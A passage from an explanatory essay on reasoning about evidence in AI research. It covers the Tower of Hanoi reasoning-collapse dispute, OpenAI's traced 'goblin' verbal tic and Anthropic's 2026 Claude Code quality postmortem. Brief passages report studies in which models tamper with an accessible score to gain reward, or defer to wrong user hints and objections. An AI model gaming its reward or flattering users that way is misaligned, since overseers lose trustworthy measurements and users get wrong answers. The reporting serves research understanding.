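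Lawsen then proposed that models misjudge how much room they have and end their lists early. The moves they did list would then be correct. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised paper that the models typically made a wrong move long before the end. With 8 disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50, some 500 tokens into the list. Stopping early may explain some failed answers, but not the ones that contain a wrong move.

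*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so it wasn't failing for lack of room. The paper concluded that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. The result doesn't establish that, because small errors can also add up over many short requests. If each request covered 10 moves, 8 disks would take 26 requests, and a model that got 95% of requests right would finish only 26% of puzzles.

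Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play one move at a time through software that showed them the new position and blocked illegal moves. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole answer, often by getting stuck in loops. Losing track of the disks cannot explain this, since the models could see where they were. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once and used the models without their reasoning modes. They also repeated the estimate that Lawsen had abandoned, and their printed formula omits a square root, so it gives 13 disks where they report 7 or 8.

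Lawsen asked several models to write a short computer program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. This rules out the possibility that the models had never learned the method. It leaves open whether they can carry the method out, which the models Apple tested had failed to do even when they were given it.

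### Slips that add up

Suppose that a model has the right method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. A Tower of Hanoi of 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, so the chance of a perfect answer is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

The same model would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks and under 2% of those with 12. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles. If it made errors at a constant rate per move, it should have solved about 3% with 9 disks. Its accuracy did collapse at 9 disks, which a constant error rate could explain without a sudden loss of ability.

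The same arithmetic makes the Tower of Hanoi a poor gauge of progress. A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves has an even chance of making 693 moves without one, enough to solve the puzzle with 9 disks. Cutting the error rate to one per 10,000 raises that to 6,931 moves, enough for only 12 disks.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the related objection that models normally choose each token partly at random, so some choices might go wrong over hundreds of moves. When they switched the randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, failing at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random choice as the cause of the collapse, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

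A constant error rate does conflict with another reported result. If half of a model's attempts have gone wrong by move 50, a constant rate implies that it will finish only 65% of 5-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished nearly all of them. It also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with 10. So slips must become more frequent in larger puzzles. The constant-rate explanation was precise but false, and its failure showed that a better one has to account for this increase.

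In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models made errors more often as a task went on, even when there was nothing to plan. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written working, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Reasoning models did not show this effect, so it can't be why the reasoning models Apple tested failed. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' study also kept going for much longer, with GPT-5 managing more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

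Raju and Netrapalli (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle and gave them a rule for finding which disk to move at each step. The player writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the models did not have to discover a strategy.

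Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text, until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

Suppose a model gets 100 moves right half the time. A constant rate of slips then implies 84% accuracy at 25 moves, 71% at 50 and 25% at 200. For the same lengths, the formula gives almost 100%, 94% and 16%. These figures are closer to what Apple found, which was nearly perfect answers to short puzzles and then a steep fall.

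A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. But the formula can still fail, and it failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it use one method throughout, the formula fitted. Their explanation of the failure was not ad hoc, because the second experiment could have contradicted it.

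### A boat that was too small

Apple used a boat for two with 2 or 3 pairs of actors and agents, and a boat for three with larger groups. Lawsen pointed out that a boat for three can't get more than 5 pairs across under the rules, so every attempt with 6 or more pairs was bound to fail. Lawsen added that the models lost marks for correctly recognising this, but gave no example of a model that had recognised it.

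The revised paper leaves out the impossible puzzles. It explains that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It also notes that the models mostly failed from 3 pairs onwards, although 3 pairs can cross in 11 trips. The impossible puzzles therefore explain the zero scores for the largest groups, but not why the models began failing at 3 pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably got 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat that holds four people. This task is easier than its size suggests, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 trips. The result still shows that a long answer alone is not enough to make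 a model fail.

Gemini did worst with 4 and 5 pairs in a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that larger groups are easier with the same boat because they have more solutions, but by the rule in their paper, those larger puzzles have no solution. Gemini did well with the boat for two, which suggests that failing at 3 pairs was a weakness of the models Apple chose rather than of reasoning models in general.

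The marking also caused disputes. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World instruction to find the shortest solution, but the marking program accepted any solution that worked. A model that followed the instruction was attempting a much harder problem than the one it was marked on. The instruction printed in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest solution. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for Checker Jumping and reported that this did not help either, but the printed method is to try every possible move and back up when stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so only their Tower of Hanoi result shows that models fail even when they have the steps.

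### What newer models do

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). These two models remained stable on River Crossing at every level of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro was among those that failed, yet it solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the other models failed at the third. Difficulty evidently depends on the kind of puzzle as well as its size.

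Utsho and colleagues reason that a model that truly follows a method should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But the formula they give for slips at a constant rate implies a steep fall even for a model that follows the method apart from the odd slip. Both explanations predict the same curve, so the curve can't rule out either one. They also record a "collapse" whenever a model produces no complete, readable answer within its token limit, which combines the failures that Lawsen wanted to separate. The program they print for marking Checker Jumping also lets a checker jump over one of its own colour, which the rules forbid.

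Laboratories have since released stronger models than any of these six. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right in 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It would be hard to argue today that language models cannot reason at all. But a better model's success does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong around move 50 in 2025.

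Part of the original question is about what to call the failure. The evidence suggests that the 2025 models had the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues call it a failure of execution, as distinct from planning. The models that got stuck in loops when they played one move at a time may also have had trouble planning, so "execution" probably doesn't fully describe the failure either.

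### Choosing the controls and the verdict first

In much of this dispute, people thought of a rival explanation after Apple had published its conclusion, and then tested it. A study on another subject shows how to consider and test more rivals before publishing. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Models that saw the exact test questions scored 0.24, which could reflect a little self-knowledge. Each of the study's controls tests another explanation for such a score.

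| Control | Rival it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" | The model is describing AI models in general | The general answers did at least as well (0.28) |
| Use other models' answers about themselves | The same rival | These did better (0.35) |
| Show a different model the record of past behaviour | Anyone could make the prediction from the record | The other model scored 0.28, against 0.19 for the model itself |
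| Calculate the best score that noisy data allow | The scores are low only because the data are noisy | Models typically reached about 27% of the best possible |
| Train a model on its own record, then measure its behaviour again | Training changes the behaviour as well as the prediction | It did |

The score of 0.24 was real but was not evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also wrote down their claims before looking at the final part of their data, which they scored only once.

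Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, likewise asks researchers to settle in advance which result would count against which hypothesis. A plan of this kind for the Tower of Hanoi might be:

| Rival | Control | Result that would count against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long | Ask for only the first 100 moves of a 10-disk puzzle | Wrong moves are as common as in full answers |
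| The model chooses to stop | Mark unfinished lists separately from wrong moves | Most failed answers contain a wrong move |
| The model lacks the method | Supply a rule for every move | Accuracy does not improve |
| The model recites a memorised solution | Relabel the disks at random | Accuracy does not fall |
| The model slips at a constant rate | Compare the first wrong move across sizes | Slips come earlier in larger puzzles |

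Researchers have run versions of most of these controls, but on different models and with different instructions, so a rival hypothesis that one team ruled out for Gemini may still explain Claude's failures. Running all the controls on one model would avoid this problem, though the table would still cover only the rivals that someone has thought of. *LEAD* (2026) usefully refines the controls by having the model write down the position after every move, so that researchers can distinguish a wrong choice of move from a wrong record of where the disks are.

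Impossible puzzles can be useful if the experimenter knows they are impossible. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them loaded or spun beyond the point of failure. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. Controls that Yang and Wang had prepared ruled out two explanations, poor calculation and an inability to recognise an impossible design. The model worked out the limits accurately when asked for those alone. When asked only whether a new set of designs was feasible, it rejected every impossible one and accepted every possible one. It failed when it had to give a full answer. Lawsen's assumption that models would recognise an impossible river crossing and say so is therefore unsafe.

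Yang and Wang decided in advance how they would judge some of their results, and kept to those rules when they were inconvenient. They used a program to sort the models' replies by whether each reply admitted that the design was impossible, and a second coder checked a sample. The threshold they had set was 85% agreement. For one class of reply, the coder agreed with the program on 32 of 38 (84%), so they reported that the check only partly supported their program. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could easily have called 84% good agreement.

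Yang and Wang also checked the answer key. Two programs that use different methods had to agree on each limit, the kind of check that would have caught the error in the river crossings. But two programs can share an assumption and agree on a wrong answer. The beams had two sections of different strength meeting at a support, and the question did not state which strength applied there. Using the stronger one made 14 of the 20 "impossible" beams possible. Yang and Wang reran the test with the rule stated, and Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

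Expert-written answer keys can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. An examiner who checks only the model's working when it disagrees with the key will miss such errors, and will miss more of them as models improve.

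## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

In late 2025, people began to notice goblins, gremlins and other creatures in ChatGPT's metaphors. Engineers can easily assume, without saying so, that rewarding a playful style in one part of a product will change how the model writes only in that part. That prediction failed, although no test score fell. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had used in training.

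### Two thirds of the goblins in a fortieth of the answers

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 that November, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish how common the words had been before. A rise from 4 mentions of "goblin" per million answers to 11 would also be 175%, and few people would have noticed it. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

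"Something changed with GPT-5.1" would have been true, but it would have ruled out very little. Goblins might have become popular online, and the model might have picked them up from its training text. Users might have been asking about fantasy games more often. Or OpenAI might have accidentally taught the model the habit.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and staff looked at which answers contained them. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, which worked by giving the model extra instructions. The "Nerdy" personality asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The instructions that OpenAI has published do not mention creatures. "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the rate of mentions in "Nerdy"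 responses was higher by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

This counts against the hypothesis that goblins were simply in fashion, which should have affected every personality. If every personality had mentioned goblins equally often, "Nerdy" would have accounted for 2.5% of the mentions. A playful personality might use a fashionable word several times as often as the others, but it is hard to believe that fashion alone would make it do so 78 times as often. ICARUS helped to locate OPERA's fault in a similar way, because a cause that two groups share should affect both.

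Two other explanations were still possible. People who chose "Nerdy" might have liked talking about goblins, or its instructions might have caused the mentions even without training. Whatever was special about "Nerdy", a third of the goblin mentions had appeared without it.

### The reward that favoured goblins

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI suspected this stage because mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

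Comparing outputs for the same task was important. Suppose goblins turn up mostly in answers about fantasy games, and those answers happen to score well. A comparison across all tasks would then make mentioning goblins seem to raise the score even if it had no effect.

If the reward had been indifferent to creatures, it should have favoured them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If the datasets are independent, the probability of 16 or more out of 21 by chance is

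27,896 / 2²¹ ≈ 1.3%,

and with more datasets it would be smaller still. Searching through many rewards weakens this evidence, just as testing all 16 parts of the lettuce cabinet would probably have produced a false alarm. With 20 indifferent rewards, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 24%. But the reward that stood out belonged to the personality that staff already suspected for a different reason, and the chance of that particular one doing so well is still only 1.3%.

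The comparison does not show that the word itself raised the score. An answer with a goblin in it is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward may have been responding to those. Biologists face the same difficulty with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts how the biologist Malte Andersson cut feathers from some males and glued them onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. OpenAI does not report an equivalent test, which would be to replace "little goblin" with "little glitch" in the same answer and score it again.

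Whether the reward favours goblins specifically or playfulness in general hardly affects how the habit grows, because training makes the whole answer more probable, including the goblin. But it does affect the repair. If the reward favours playfulness in general, the model may start mentioning some other mascot once the goblins are removed.

### Goblins that nobody had rewarded

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the "Nerdy" instructions, so it did not explain the goblins elsewhere. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, both with and without those instructions. As mentions rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the rate went from 78 to 156 per 100,000 answers under "Nerdy", it would have gone from about 1 to 2 elsewhere. (These rates are invented, since OpenAI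 published only the comparison.)

These outputs came from training, so a change in what users wanted to talk about can hardly explain the rise. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, because the model learned it under one set of instructions and then showed it under others.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, some of which are outputs from earlier training. If the reward makes goblins more common in those outputs, more goblins end up in the examples, and a model trained on them mentions goblins even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

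### What retraining would have shown

OpenAI's case for transfer rests on a correlation between two rates, which could have risen together because one drove the other or because they had a common cause. For example, if some other reward had favoured creatures under all instructions, mentions would have risen in both conditions, quite possibly by the same proportion.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI could have repeated the training with one thing changed. Two such repeats would be enough to distinguish the three most obvious explanations of the goblins outside "Nerdy":

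| Why mentions rose outside "Nerdy" | Train without the "Nerdy" reward | Keep the reward, but remove creatures from the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| The habit carried over directly | No rise | Rise |
| The model imitated reused outputs | No rise | No rise |
| Another reward favours creatures | Rise | Rise |

The first repeat would need new fine-tuning examples, because the old ones might already mention goblins. OpenAI reports neither experiment. Retraining a large model is expensive, though running the experiments on a smaller model might have produced useful results.

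One repeat of each kind might not be enough. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. The results included a model that claimed human-like feelings, a Party loyalist and one that wrote hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a model that sets its own rewards probably drifts much more than one with a fixed reward. Still, if a single run without the "Nerdy" reward produced no goblins, that might be luck.

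Even without retraining, the reward is by far the most likely cause of the goblins under the "Nerdy" personality. It favours goblin words and applies to that personality, and separate investigations of live traffic and of training both pointed to it. It is less certain that the reward also caused the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI did not calculate how large a rise the reward should have produced, whereas the Pioneer investigators could compare their heat model with the anomaly's size as well as its direction and change over time.

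### The drop and the second rise

OpenAI retired "Nerdy" in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This was an ablation, the removal of one component to see what changes. But the drop is weak evidence about whether the reward caused the habit. If the answers that would have used "Nerdy" now mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%, whether the habit came from the reward or from the instructions alone.

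The drop counts against the idea that "Nerdy" simply attracted people who like goblins. Those people could still use ChatGPT with another personality, and they would presumably have kept talking about goblins.

GPT-5.5 never had the "Nerdy" personality in public use, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. The personality's instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so the rise fits what they found. But it doesn't show whether the reward, the reused examples or something else was responsible.

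When OpenAI employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. The company added an instruction to suppress the mentions and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. Making both changes is a sensible repair, but it's a poor test of whether the reward caused the problem. If a later model doesn't mention goblins, nobody will know which change worked, because the filter might have reduced the mentions even if the reward hadn't caused them.

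### Experiments on how rewarded habits spread

Soubki and colleagues tested on small models whether a habit can grow when nobody rewards it. Their mathematics starts from an equation that the geneticist George Price devised to describe natural selection. For a habit that can be read off the text, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is 1 if an answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which one step of training multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if training favours answers that show the habit. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each step makes such answers 5% more probable. After one step the rate is 1.05 in 1,000. After 50 steps at the same pace it is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, in 1,000. If the model had never mentioned goblins, there would have been no such answers for the reward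 to make more probable.

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever makes training favour the habit. Soubki and colleagues found that it closely matched the changes they measured, which shows that they estimated the terms well but doesn't rule out any cause. Their comparison of training conditions is more informative. They trained a small model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the models with wrong hints.

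Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, hardly followed the wrong ones at all. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brings no extra reward. Soubki and colleagues repeated each condition three times. Their result makes it more plausible that mentions of goblins could spread because they occurred alongside high scores, although they did not test whether a habit spreads to instructions under which it earns no reward.

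Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, addressed that question more directly. They had a small model write lists of invented words or numbers and a second model, the judge, score each list. In some runs they told the judge that it loved elephants, for example, and in matching runs they gave it a different favourite animal. The first model never saw the judge's instructions, and the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. After 80 steps of training, they measured which animal the first model preferred.

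They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few of the lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, they established that the preference had moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. For two combinations, they repeated the training after removing the difference between the judges' scores but keeping everything the judges had in common, and the shift disappeared.

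The goblin investigation lacked an experiment like that second step, which shows that a difference in reward on one task can cause a change on another. Such spread can't be assumed. Kim and Choi detected none in the other 29 combinations, though some effects may have been too small to detect. They also detected none when the judge came from a different family of models. Goblins could spread more easily because the word itself appeared in the answers that OpenAI was rewarding.

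Developers sometimes want rewarded behaviour to spread to new situations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained models in realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. According to OpenAI's summary, the models also improved on tests unlike anything in that training, even when the training situations came from a single domain. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Truthfulness is useful in almost any conversation, so it may spread more readily than a habit of mentioning goblins.

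Some evidence also supports the later stages of OpenAI's account. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in four test environments learned shortcuts, such as tampering with a score they could access. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases the usual performance score stayed the same or rose while the shortcut became more common, which may be why OpenAI had not learned about the goblins from any benchmark.

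None of these experiments can show how much each cause contributed to ChatGPT's goblins. The blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* criticizes OpenAI for not reporting how much came from the "Nerdy" instructions, the reward, the fine-tuning examples, and users who imitated the model and fed its style back to it. It also criticizes the lack of absolute rates and margins of error. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a method for part of this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and they have checked it on several models and training set-ups. Applying it to the goblins would require OpenAI's training records.

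## Claude Code's decline in early 2026: three faults at once

OpenAI traced most of its goblins to one reward, but a product can also get worse for several unrelated reasons, and finding one does not rule out the others. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, had become careless and forgetful. In a postmortem published on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company blamed three separate changes to the product.

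### Three changes in six weeks

An effort setting in Claude Code controls how much the model reasons in writing before it acts. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found that the model thought so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had made the model slightly less capable but much quicker.

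Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The second change, which Anthropic made on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the model kept working with hardly any record of its reasons.

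On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions sent with every request. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
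| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

No more than two of the faults were active on any one day, but they affected different people. On 30 March, someone who kept the default effort and returned to a session after a long lunch would have been affected by two faults, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and worked without a break would have been affected by none. The two might have disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Across all users, the faults looked like a general decline that came and went.

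### What else could have caused the complaints

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was deliberately making its models worse to save it. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. The denial does little to rule out the speculation, since the company would probably have issued it either way. The deletion bug is better evidence against it, because Anthropic thinks the bug used more computing power, and a plan to save computing power would aim to use less.

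But lowering the default effort was a deliberate choice, and all three changes would have saved computing power if they had worked as intended. A day after the postmortem, Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). A shortage of computing power could explain why the company made the changes that lowered quality. The postmortem is therefore evidence against a plan to make Claude worse, but not against a willingness to risk some quality to save computing power.

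The most detailed case for rationing came from outside Anthropic, in Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Vanik had Claude analyse logs from 6,852 of his sessions. Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning in March, so the analysis estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. If Anthropic was rationing reasoning, it should have been shorter during American working hours, but after early March it was 18% shorter outside those hours.

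The analysis still concluded that reasoning depended on load, because reasoning had become more uneven from hour to hour. The typical signature in the highest hour was 8.8 times as long as in the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the highest hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that had fewer than 100 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6.

The decline could also have come from a fault in the servers that run the models. Anthropic says it quickly confirmed that neither the servers nor the API, through which programmers send requests to the models directly, was affected. A server fault should have affected API users too, but Anthropic published no measurements showing that they were unaffected. A few programmers who used the models through other companies' software complained of a similar decline, which the three changes would not explain.

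Finally, Claude Code might not have declined. Some users always complain, and Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from the usual variation. Some of the evidence quoted at the time was no better than noise. Nolan, for example, cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, up from 51% for Opus 4.1. But ordinary variation can't explain the deletion bug, because engineers found it in the code.

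### One bug, two complaints

Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the deletion bug caused this as well as the forgetfulness.

Claude Code sends the conversation so far with each request. Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid processing it all again. If part of the text changes, the cache can't be used for anything after that point. The bug kept removing reasoning from the conversation, so requests kept missing the cache. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the episode, lists the price of reading text from the cache as a tenth of the normal rate, and the price of storing it again as 1.25 or 2 times that rate. Text that misses the cache therefore costs at least 12.5 times as much as text read from it.

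The second symptom had rival explanations, even though a single mechanism could account for both symptoms. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports that a user named Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests and found that the cache always lasted an hour until 5 March, but that from 8 March most of what Claude Code stored lasted only five minutes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also records a fix on 14 April for subscribers who had switched off usage reporting and were getting the five-minute cache by mistake.

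These explanations make different predictions. The deletion bug should have drained limits only between 26 March and 10 April, and only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A five-minute cache should have drained them from early March, even in sessions with pauses of only ten minutes. Anthropic has not published a comparison. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said on 12 or 13 April that the team had ruled out faults in Claude Code's own software as the cause of the drained limits, but the postmortem later attributed them to such a fault. Cherny may have been discussing a different set of complaints, but the evidence still doesn't justify a stronger word than "believes".

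### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and staff who used the product every day. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One changed how messages were queued and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

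Staff who tried Claude Code and saw nothing wrong had therefore ruled out very little. Suppose that the display change suppressed the bug in 95% of sessions and that testers left one session in ten idle for an hour. Only 0.5% of test sessions would then show the bug, and the chance of seeing nothing in 100 sessions would be

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic does not report how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless code as faulty, so it's hard to know how useful such reviews would be.

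The length limit had also passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and ran more ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit.

A drop of 3% is easy to miss. Suppose that a model passes 70% of tasks, and that an engineer compares two runs of n tasks each, with and without the line. The standard error of the difference is

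√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

With 200 tasks in each run, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 percentage points, so the engineer couldn't distinguish a real drop of 3 points from chance. The engineer would need about 1,900 tasks in each run to make the drop twice the standard error, though comparing the runs task by task could reduce this number. Anthropic does not report how many tasks it used. If it ran many evaluations, the score on one of them might have dropped by chance, but the same evaluation is less likely to show a chance drop for both models.

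### The three bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes similar overlapping faults eight months earlier, in August and September 2025. On 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. This fault affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made it worse. In the worst hour of 31 August, it affected 16%. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

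On 25 August a wrong setting on one type of chip began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then came and went depending on what else was running and whether debugging tools were on.

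In both years, something unrelated hid a bug, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn's complaint that Anthropic planned more model evaluations when it seemed to lack simple tests of individual pieces of code. His point is a good one because a model often recovers from a bad token, so its overall score may hardly change, whereas a test of the code that picks tokens would fail outright.

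The 2025 faults were in the servers, so people had good reason to suspect the servers again in 2026. Unlike the 2025 account, which gives the share of traffic that some of the faults affected, the 2026 account gives no such figures, so outsiders can't work out how much of the decline each change caused.

It is hard to know when a list of several faults is complete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public notice of the incident, reported two bugs on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later reported three.

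### Twenty suspects and a million combinations

Suppose that a tool has got worse after 20 changes. This is a modest number, since Anthropic's changelog lists ten releases of Claude Code between 10 and 18 April, several of them with more than 20 changes each. If exactly one change is at fault, there are 20 hypotheses. If any number may be at fault, there are

2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

An engineer runs the tool with only the first ten changes. Assume for now that a harmful change always causes a visible failure.

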